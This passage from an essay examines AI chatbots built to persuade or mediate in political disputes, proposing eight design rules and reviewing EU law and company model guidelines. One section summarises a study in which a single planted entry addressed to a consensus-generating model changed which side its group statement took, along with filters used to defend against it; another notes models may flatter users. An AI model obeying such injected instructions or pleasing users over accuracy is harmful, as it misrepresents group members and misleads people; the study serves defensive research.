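McKenna's main worry applies even when an AI recommends the right position and supports it with real evidence and sound reasons. He thinks it can be rational to be convinced by a good argument from a machine, but he worries about the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that a society uses to think about its problems. People need time to come up with arguments and get them heard, while a model can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Only a few companies have the resources to build the leading models, and even with good intentions, they could come to determine which arguments most people encounter.

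A midpoint persuader would distort this stock of arguments in an unusual way. If millions of people used Walter's chatbot, the arguments for more aid and for less might balance, but all of them would be reasons to move toward option 4, which is existing policy. Only people already at option 4 would hear no objections to their position, since the chatbot would have nowhere to move them.

McKenna describes AI as about as persuasive as people and doubts it will become much more so. The experiments in which models outdid champion debaters are evidence against this view, but they also make his worry about how many arguments a few companies can spread more serious.

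It is less clear that these companies will decide what the arguments are used for. Walter set up his chatbot with a prompt, and many other people could do the same. The companies' power may lie more in deciding what their models will refuse to argue. GPT-5.2 argued against conspiracy theories it had instructions to promote, which was a welcome result. A similar decision about aid to Ukraine would affect many conversations at once, and few people would know.

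According to McKenna, ethical rules may not end the dispute either. People who distrust a vaccine will also doubt that a chatbot promoting it is accurate and balanced, so they will argue about whether it meets the rules.

### The case for seeking agreement

Critics often compare AI with citizens' assemblies, which very few people get to join. These assemblies typically have between 50 and 200 members, according to *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026).

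Members of the team that built the Habermas Machine later defended AI mediation by appealing to a problem described by James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll. Ideally, everyone in a democracy takes part, counts equally and thinks issues through, but existing methods tend to achieve at most two of these. A national vote includes everyone and counts them equally, but doesn't require anyone to think. A deliberative poll gives people time to think and an equal voice, but only a few hundred can attend. Online forums are open to all and allow discussion, but well-organised groups can dominate them.

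The developers think an AI mediator could ease this conflict. It costs little to run, its voting rule can give each person the same weight, and with reliable sources it could also inform people. For 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would draft a statement for each table, merge those statements in groups of ten, and then merge the ten results.

This would let many more people take part, but equality could suffer. Suppose two people at every table share an objection and each table's statement leaves it out. At the next stage, the machine has no record of the objection, although 200 of the 1,000 residents hold it. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, as the developers point out, so they might at least notice where the objection disappeared.

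The developers also describe an American dispute that shows how delay can do harm. In the early 2000s, many people thought the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair, for example to older patients. Patients, doctors and other experts spent many years working out new rules, which won wide praise. Until they finished, hospitals had to use the old rules, because each kidney still had to go to someone while the disagreement continued.

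These people needed a shared rule, and they could accept one without sharing the same values. One person might care most about medical urgency and another about how many years of life a transplant would add, and both could accept a formula that took account of each. The developers similarly use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the sake of a discussion, without necessarily believing it deeply. A group's statement could even say that its members agree on one point and disagree on another. Zaghouani would require each draft to name the value conflicts it leaves unresolved.

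People can agree on a particular policy even if their values conflict permanently, which answers much of Berlin's objection. Ruth might want fewer people in prison out of mercy, and Carl because prisons are expensive, but both can support the same bill. If prisons became cheap, Carl might withdraw his support, but he would have a reason to.

The kidney case supports mediators better than it supports midpoint persuaders. A hospital can't give the same kidney to two patients, so people have to settle on one rule. Congress can set a level of aid by voting while Ruth still wants 6 and Carl still wants 2. They need to accept the decision for now, but they don't have to change their opinions.

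### Helping people deliberate without persuading them

Enríquez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want AI to translate, summarise long debates, help people express themselves and show them what others think. They reject using it to influence what people conclude. They argue that if an AI manufactures consensus through persuasion, people miss "the civic learning that makes agreement valuable". But they also think that inaction does harm, because it leaves public debate to platforms designed to hold people's attention.

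Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between discovering a consensus and generating one. In the group discussing the voting age, one member might have written, "Let's try it in local elections first." If an AI noticed that both sides liked this sentence, it would have discovered some agreement. It would have generated the proposal if it had written the sentence itself. Enríquez and colleagues prefer discovery because generated statements may replace people's own deliberation. A discovered proposal also has an author in the group who can explain and defend it. But sometimes nobody in a group thinks of a workable compromise, and a good human mediator would then suggest one. The Habermas Machine writes its own statements, so it risks replacing deliberation, although Enríquez and colleagues also cite it as a tool that can identify emerging agreement.

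An AI can help people talk without telling them what to think. In one experiment, a model suggested rephrasings to people discussing politics with opponents. The conversations improved, and people's views on policy did not shift.

Another of their examples is less clear. A chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their own views and gave them no new information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they had considered other perspectives, and Enríquez and colleagues treat this as evidence that such a chatbot can help. It did not argue for any conclusion, so it seems to facilitate rather than persuade. But an organisation would still be steering people if it chose the questions because they made people more moderate. And if success is measured by moderation, the resident who picked the strictest vaccine rule would count as a failure for staying at 7, even if she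 answered every question carefully.

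## Design rules that would make such persuasion legitimate

Since an organisation can steer people through the way it measures success, rules about what a chatbot may write don't go far enough. The people who build and run it also need rules about what counts as success, who decides that, and what happens to anyone who still disagrees. The complaints that Ruth, Carl and the members of a mediated group could make suggest eight rules:

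1. Before the conversation starts, the operator tells people who runs and pays for the system, what result it aims at and how it chooses what to say.
2. People choose what they want from the conversation and can stop at any time without losing anything.
3. The system makes only accurate claims, including claims about what political opponents believe.
4. If the system argues for a position, it also gives the strongest considerations against that position.
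5. Nobody trains, tests or selects the system by how far it changes opinions or how many people endorse what it writes.
6. A group statement records how many members endorse it and what the others object to.
7. A public body that people can question and replace decides what the system may aim at.
8. Independent auditors check the system's effects on different groups of people.

### What people know and choose

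Under the first rule, the operator would have told Ruth about the second list of arguments. A notice could read: "This chatbot tries to bring people on both sides to the current level of aid. It gives people who want less aid different arguments from yours." Tarsney's proposal of "extreme transparency" would add the exact model, the prompt and the unedited output. Few people will read a long prompt, so the operator should put the short notice on the screen and the full text behind a link.

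An auditor can check the published prompt by running it many times and comparing its output with the live system's. It is just as important to ask users afterwards what the chatbot was trying to do. If only 40 in 100 can answer, the notice has failed, even though everyone saw it. The drawback of a notice is that it makes the chatbot less persuasive, since warnings roughly halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

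Under the second rule, Ruth might ask for the case against her own view, for both sides, or for an account of what Republicans think, and she would then be pursuing her own goal instead of Walter's. The right to leave needs separate protection because disclosure doesn't provide it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* notes that people stuck with a service that is tiresome to cancel are often fully aware of what is happening.

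Auditors can test this rule by asking to stop from test accounts and counting how many more messages arrive. They should also check that no option is preselected, because many people will leave "challenge my views" ticked if the operator has already ticked it. The drawback of a voluntary service is that it may attract people who already listen to opponents and miss the angriest partisans.

### What the system may say

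An operator could follow the third rule by giving the chatbot a list of claims with a source for each. A claim about opponents would include a number, for example that 45% of Republicans in a survey of 1,000 want aid to stay at its current level or rise. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the chatbot could say "a little under half" but not "most". It could not invent a mother with a transgender son or present itself as a fellow believer.

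A role partner would have to change more. If it speaks as a randomly chosen Republican, it should agree with Ruth about as often as real Republicans do. If it always presents the Republicans who agree with her, it should tell her what share of the party they make up.

Fact-checkers can't read every conversation, but they don't need to. Suppose one claim in 20 is false. The chance that a random sample of 60 claims contains at least one false claim is

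1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

They would need to check about 300 claims to have the same chance of catching an error rate of one in 100. The rule makes models somewhat less persuasive, because models that make more claims tend to persuade more people and to get more of those claims wrong.

The fourth rule is needed because a list of accurate claims can still be one-sided. People who reject a position are best placed to identify the strongest considerations against it. If the chatbot argues for keeping aid at its current level, the operator could ask several advocates of more aid to choose their three best points and approve the wording. The chatbot should give Ruth these points before asking for her opinion again.

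The rule doesn't require equal time for truth and falsehood. When a chatbot argues that a vaccine is safe, the strongest honest consideration on the other side may be a rare side effect, stated with its frequency. Someone who had never heard of the side effect may leave with more doubts than before. That is a drawback, but a health agency that hides the side effect will have a harder time persuading people once they find out. The drawback may be small for aid to Ukraine, since a page with the arguments for both sides did at least as well as the chatbot in Walter's second experiment on immigration.

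### What counts as success

Walter wrote his goal into a prompt, so the fifth rule has to cover prompts and tests as well as training. An operator who tried ten polite, accurate prompts and kept the one that moved the most people to option 4 would have selected for opinion change without writing anything manipulative.

Operators need another measure. They could ask people for the best arguments on each side before and after the conversation, and have graders who don't know which system was used count the accurate and relevant ones. Suppose Ruth can give three good arguments for more aid and one for less before the conversation, and three for each afterwards. The chatbot has added two good arguments, whether she ends at 6 or at 5.

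This measure has its own weakness, because a chatbot could drill people to recite arguments they don't understand. Drilling would be less useful if interviewers asked again a week later, and also asked what would follow if an argument were wrong. Such interviews take far more work than reading a number off a scale.

A mediator can't follow the fifth rule strictly. If it ignored members' endorsement, it couldn't tell which draft they accept. A sensible exception would let endorsement decide only among drafts that are accurate and that members understand in the same way. If 90% of a large group endorse a vague draft that they read in two incompatible ways, and 70% endorse another draft that everyone reads alike, the mediator should choose the second.

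To check this rule, outside auditors would need to see the training goals, the discarded versions and the reasons for discarding them. They couldn't check it by reading conversations. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* points out that "you promised to give it to me" may be a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder, and the words alone don't show which.

### Dissent and attempts to steer the group

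A statement that follows the sixth rule might begin: "Four of us want to lower the voting age for local elections. One of us opposes this because councils set taxes that most 16-year-olds don't pay." The objecting member would approve the second sentence before anyone outside the group saw it. A minister who received the statement could not mistake it for unanimous agreement, and the objection would still be included when an organiser merged the statements of many groups.

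The simplest check is to ask every dissenter whether the text contains her objection. Including every objection makes statements longer and less convenient to act on. It also threatens privacy, because in a group of five the others will easily guess who objected. An organiser could reduce this risk by publishing objections only after pooling them from several groups.

A mediator drafts its statement from what members write, so a member can also abuse that influence by addressing the model instead of the group. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, using opinions from the experiments by Tessler's team and three small, general-purpose models, not the Habermas Machine itself. A single planted entry could change which side the statement took, especially when the group was closely divided.

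They then added safeguards. A filter removed suspicious entries, another model reduced each remaining opinion to a position and a short list of reasons, and they trained the mediator further to weigh the positions correctly. The filter caught more than 99% of the planted entries and removed no genuine opinions. Together, the safeguards greatly reduced the problem when the group leaned clearly to one side. Gudiño and colleagues still expect determined attackers to find ways around any filter they know about.

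The safeguards can also conflict with the rule on dissent. A short list of reasons loses some of what a person meant, and an unusual objection is probably the easiest to lose. Members should therefore see and correct the summary of their own opinion. The organiser should also tell people if the filter removed their entry, so that they can appeal.

### Who sets the aim and who checks the effects

The seventh rule is meant for systems that a government or a large company offers to millions of people. A tenants' association can decide for itself what its mediator is for, since its members are the people affected. For the larger systems, the deciding body might be a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition, or a panel of citizens drawn by lot. It would hold hearings, publish its reasons and give permission for a year at a time. A ministry whose policy is option 4 should have no say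 in whether a chatbot promotes it.

Public control doesn't make every aim acceptable, because a majority could vote to have a chatbot talk the minority out of its views. So the body should approve kinds of help, such as explaining both sides, and leave the conclusion on disputed questions open. Ruth would then choose from the approved kinds. The process would be slow, and a chatbot about a fast-moving dispute might not be ready until after the vote it was meant to inform.

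Auditors have to look at groups separately because an average can hide a bias toward one side. Suppose liberals start at 6.0 on the aid scale and end at 5.6 after talking to a chatbot, while conservatives go from 2.0 to 2.1. The gap has narrowed from 4.0 points to 3.5, which looks like ordinary depolarization. But similar people who read a balanced text by independent editors end at 5.7 and 2.4. Compared with that text, the chatbot leaves both groups less supportive of aid, liberals by 0.1 of a point and conservatives by 0.3, which an auditor who looked only at the gap would miss.

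Auditors could compare the ratings an AI mediator predicted with the ratings members gave. If the predictions are accurate for most people but 20 points too high for those who write in a second language, the mediator is choosing statements based on inflated estimates of how much these members like them.

One audit before release isn't enough. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* warns that long interactions allow persuasion in small steps that people may not notice, and that there are too many conversations to review by hand. Auditors should follow a sample of users over months. They will need to know each user's party, language and perhaps ethnicity, which some will reasonably refuse to share.

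### Ruth's chatbot rebuilt

In paraphrase, the main instructions in Walter's prompt were:

> Bring everyone to option 4.
> Use one list of arguments for people who want more aid and another for people who want less.
> Make sure they like you by the end.
> Finish only when they are convinced.

Under the new rules, the prompt might read:

> Tell people who runs this service and what it is for, and link to these instructions.
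> Ask whether they want the case for another option, both sides, or a report of what each party's voters think.
> Use only the sourced claims on the attached list, which is the same for everyone. Give poll results as numbers.
> Whenever you argue for an option, also give the strongest points against it.
> It does not matter which option they choose. Stop when they ask.

If Ruth asks for the case for option 4, the chatbot now gives her the share of GDP as well as the dollar total, along with the best reasons for sending more. The chatbot has not failed if she ends at 6 or at 5.

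The operator has to do the rest outside the prompt, by keeping opinion change out of the tests, getting the aim approved and paying for audits. A new prompt also can't remove habits a model learned in training. Developers train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the rebuilt chatbot may still try to please Ruth without being told to.

By most of the accounts of manipulation, the chatbot would no longer be manipulative. Breakey's conditions no longer apply, because it doesn't hold back evidence and Ruth knows what it is doing. Gorin's test, taken alone, might still count it as manipulative, as it does debating-club speakers. Susser and his co-authors would find little that is covert. People who define manipulation as pressure would have no objection once Ruth can leave whenever she likes. On the trickery view, the operator isn't trying to mislead her, though by Hanna's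 objective standard any false claim the chatbot still makes could give her a bad reason.

The answer is less certain under Klenk's account. The operator now cares whether Ruth sees the reasons, but if the model still tends to please, that tendency may shape some of its wording regardless of those reasons.

Tarsney would want to see how the chatbot affected Ruth's views. She may remember the $175 billion but forget the 0.35%, and so end up further from the view she would hold after reading a full briefing. The chatbot would then have misled her by his standard, even though its operator had followed every rule.

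### A tool built for disagreement

Some designers have already given up the midpoint as a goal. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a prototype called CONSIDER for disputes such as abortion, immigration and war. They argue that these disputes often have no principled middle ground, because each side can start from a coherent set of values. They also object to measuring success by movement on a scale, since someone who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the AI.

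They take their goal from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill gave three reasons for listening to an opposing view: it may be right, it may be partly right, and even if it is wrong, answering it helps people understand their own position. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree.

A session begins with the user picking a topic and narrowing it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary that she can correct. A second agent uses the summary to write an opposing profile, with its own values and commitments. A third argues from that profile, asks questions, and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values. Finally, other models analyse the conversation and show her where the two positions agreed and where they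 still differed.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users or echo their wording, so an opponent invented during the conversation might gradually adopt the user's view. A separate, fixed profile makes the opponent more likely to stay consistent.

CONSIDER does well on several of the rules. Its prompts and code are public, users confirm the description of their own view, and nobody counts moderation as success. It does less well on accuracy, because the prototype can't search for evidence to verify factual claims. The strength of the opposing case is also uncertain. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that the model may draw on a narrow range of moral outlooks while appearing to offer variety.

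The final analysis rates the user's "epistemic humility", meaning how far she acknowledged uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously. This rating could bring back some of the pressure the designers wanted to avoid. A woman who has thought about abortion for 20 years and answers every objection might score lower than someone who keeps saying he isn't sure. If a later version used the rating to choose between prompts, it would again reward softening.

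Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify other risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people, adopt its vocabulary to describe their own values, or treat the exchange as a contest. Challenging a belief that is part of someone's identity might strengthen the belief or distress the person. CONSIDER shows that such a tool can be built, but researchers haven't yet tested whether it works or how it affects its users.

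### What European law permits

The European Union restricts manipulative AI, but much less strictly than these rules would. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act prohibits a system only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim at, or result in, "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons". They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
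- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment rolled back nothing that already applied, according to the legal summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the ban on harmful manipulation remains.

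The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. The guidelines describe a persuasive system as one that explains its objectives and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Consent also matters. The guidelines give the example of an app that teaches a language by subliminal techniques, which isn't manipulative if its users know about the techniques and freely agree to them.

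Walter's chatbot fits only part of this description, because it explained one of its objectives but not its method. Passing a fact-check wouldn't settle the matter, since the Commission cites a consumer law ruling that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. Letting software choose the messages wouldn't exempt an operator either, because the prohibition also covers systems that manipulate without any human intending it.

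The chatbot would still almost certainly be lawful under Article 5, because nobody suffers significant harm when Ruth moves from 6 to 5. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says that wider harm to society may add to these. It says the prohibition does not cover manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, such as a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

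Article 5 therefore permits a consensus-seeking persuader, and would probably permit one that hid its aim. Regulators consider how many people are affected when they judge how serious a harm is, so a national campaign shortly before an election might receive closer attention than an experiment with a few hundred people. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

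Other EU rules fill some of the gap. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. The 2026 amendment did not delay the article's transparency duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. But from this disclosure Ruth would learn only the least informative of the things she might want to know. An operator that ran a persuader as online political advertising would also have to disclose its use of AI in targeting and get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them.

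### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the company's main statement of the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. A Lawfare commentary notes that the constitution also calls for "professional reticence" on contested political questions.

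A model that followed this guidance could probably run the rebuilt chatbot, which argues for an option only when Ruth asks. It should hesitate over Walter's prompt, because the prompt has it promote one answer to a political question without disclosing how it chooses its arguments. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and says some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

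Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but its constitution makes an exception where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Civic persuasion looks like such a case. An operator who wants agreement has a reason to keep rewording a request until the model judges it acceptable, and a fixed requirement to give both sides is harder to get around this way. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026), the company has also tightened its usage policy on election targeting, effective 12 November 2026.

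The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or omission. It allowed general political persuasion but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. Neither provision clearly covers Walter's chatbot. The agenda was Walter's, not the model's, and the chatbot chose arguments to suit Ruth's starting position without exploiting any obvious weakness. The rebuilt chatbot would raise neither problem.

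Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around the rules. This would limit an instruction like Walter's to end the conversation only once the participant is convinced. A model that had run out of accurate arguments would have to stop with Ruth unconvinced. But this kind of human control doesn't settle which humans should choose the aim, and a company's code can't provide the public process that the seventh rule requires.

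### When the rules conflict

The rules can undermine the case for building a persuader in the first place. Suppose an agency expects to reach 100,000 people and to move each of them 0.39 of a point toward the middle, as Walter's first experiment did on average. That makes 39,000 points of movement in total. Now suppose that disclosure halves the effect and that only one person in ten chooses to take part:

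10,000 × 0.195 = 1,950 points.

The total has fallen by 95%, which leaves the agency little basis for defending the chatbot by its effect on national polarization. It could still offer the chatbot to the 10,000 people who wanted it, but it would have to justify the cost by what they learned. If the agency drops disclosure to recover the larger total, most of the benefit comes from people who didn't know what they were taking part in or wouldn't have agreed to it.

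Some conflicts between these rules are matters of degree, and the people affected can reasonably settle them in different ways. For example, auditors who can't collect ethnicity can still compare language groups, and an organiser can leave out some detail about objections to protect the people who made them. But people can't agree to give up accuracy in the same way, because a person can't consent to a particular false claim without learning that it is false.

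Accuracy may also work against the aim of lowering hostility. Suppose Ruth asks about a policy she cares about deeply, guessing that 30% of Republicans agree with her, and the true figure is 10%. An honest role partner has to tell her, and she may like Republicans less afterwards. The operator could avoid this by offering only topics on which the parties overlap, but Ruth would then overestimate how much they agree. She should be able to choose the topic, even if the answer makes her angrier.
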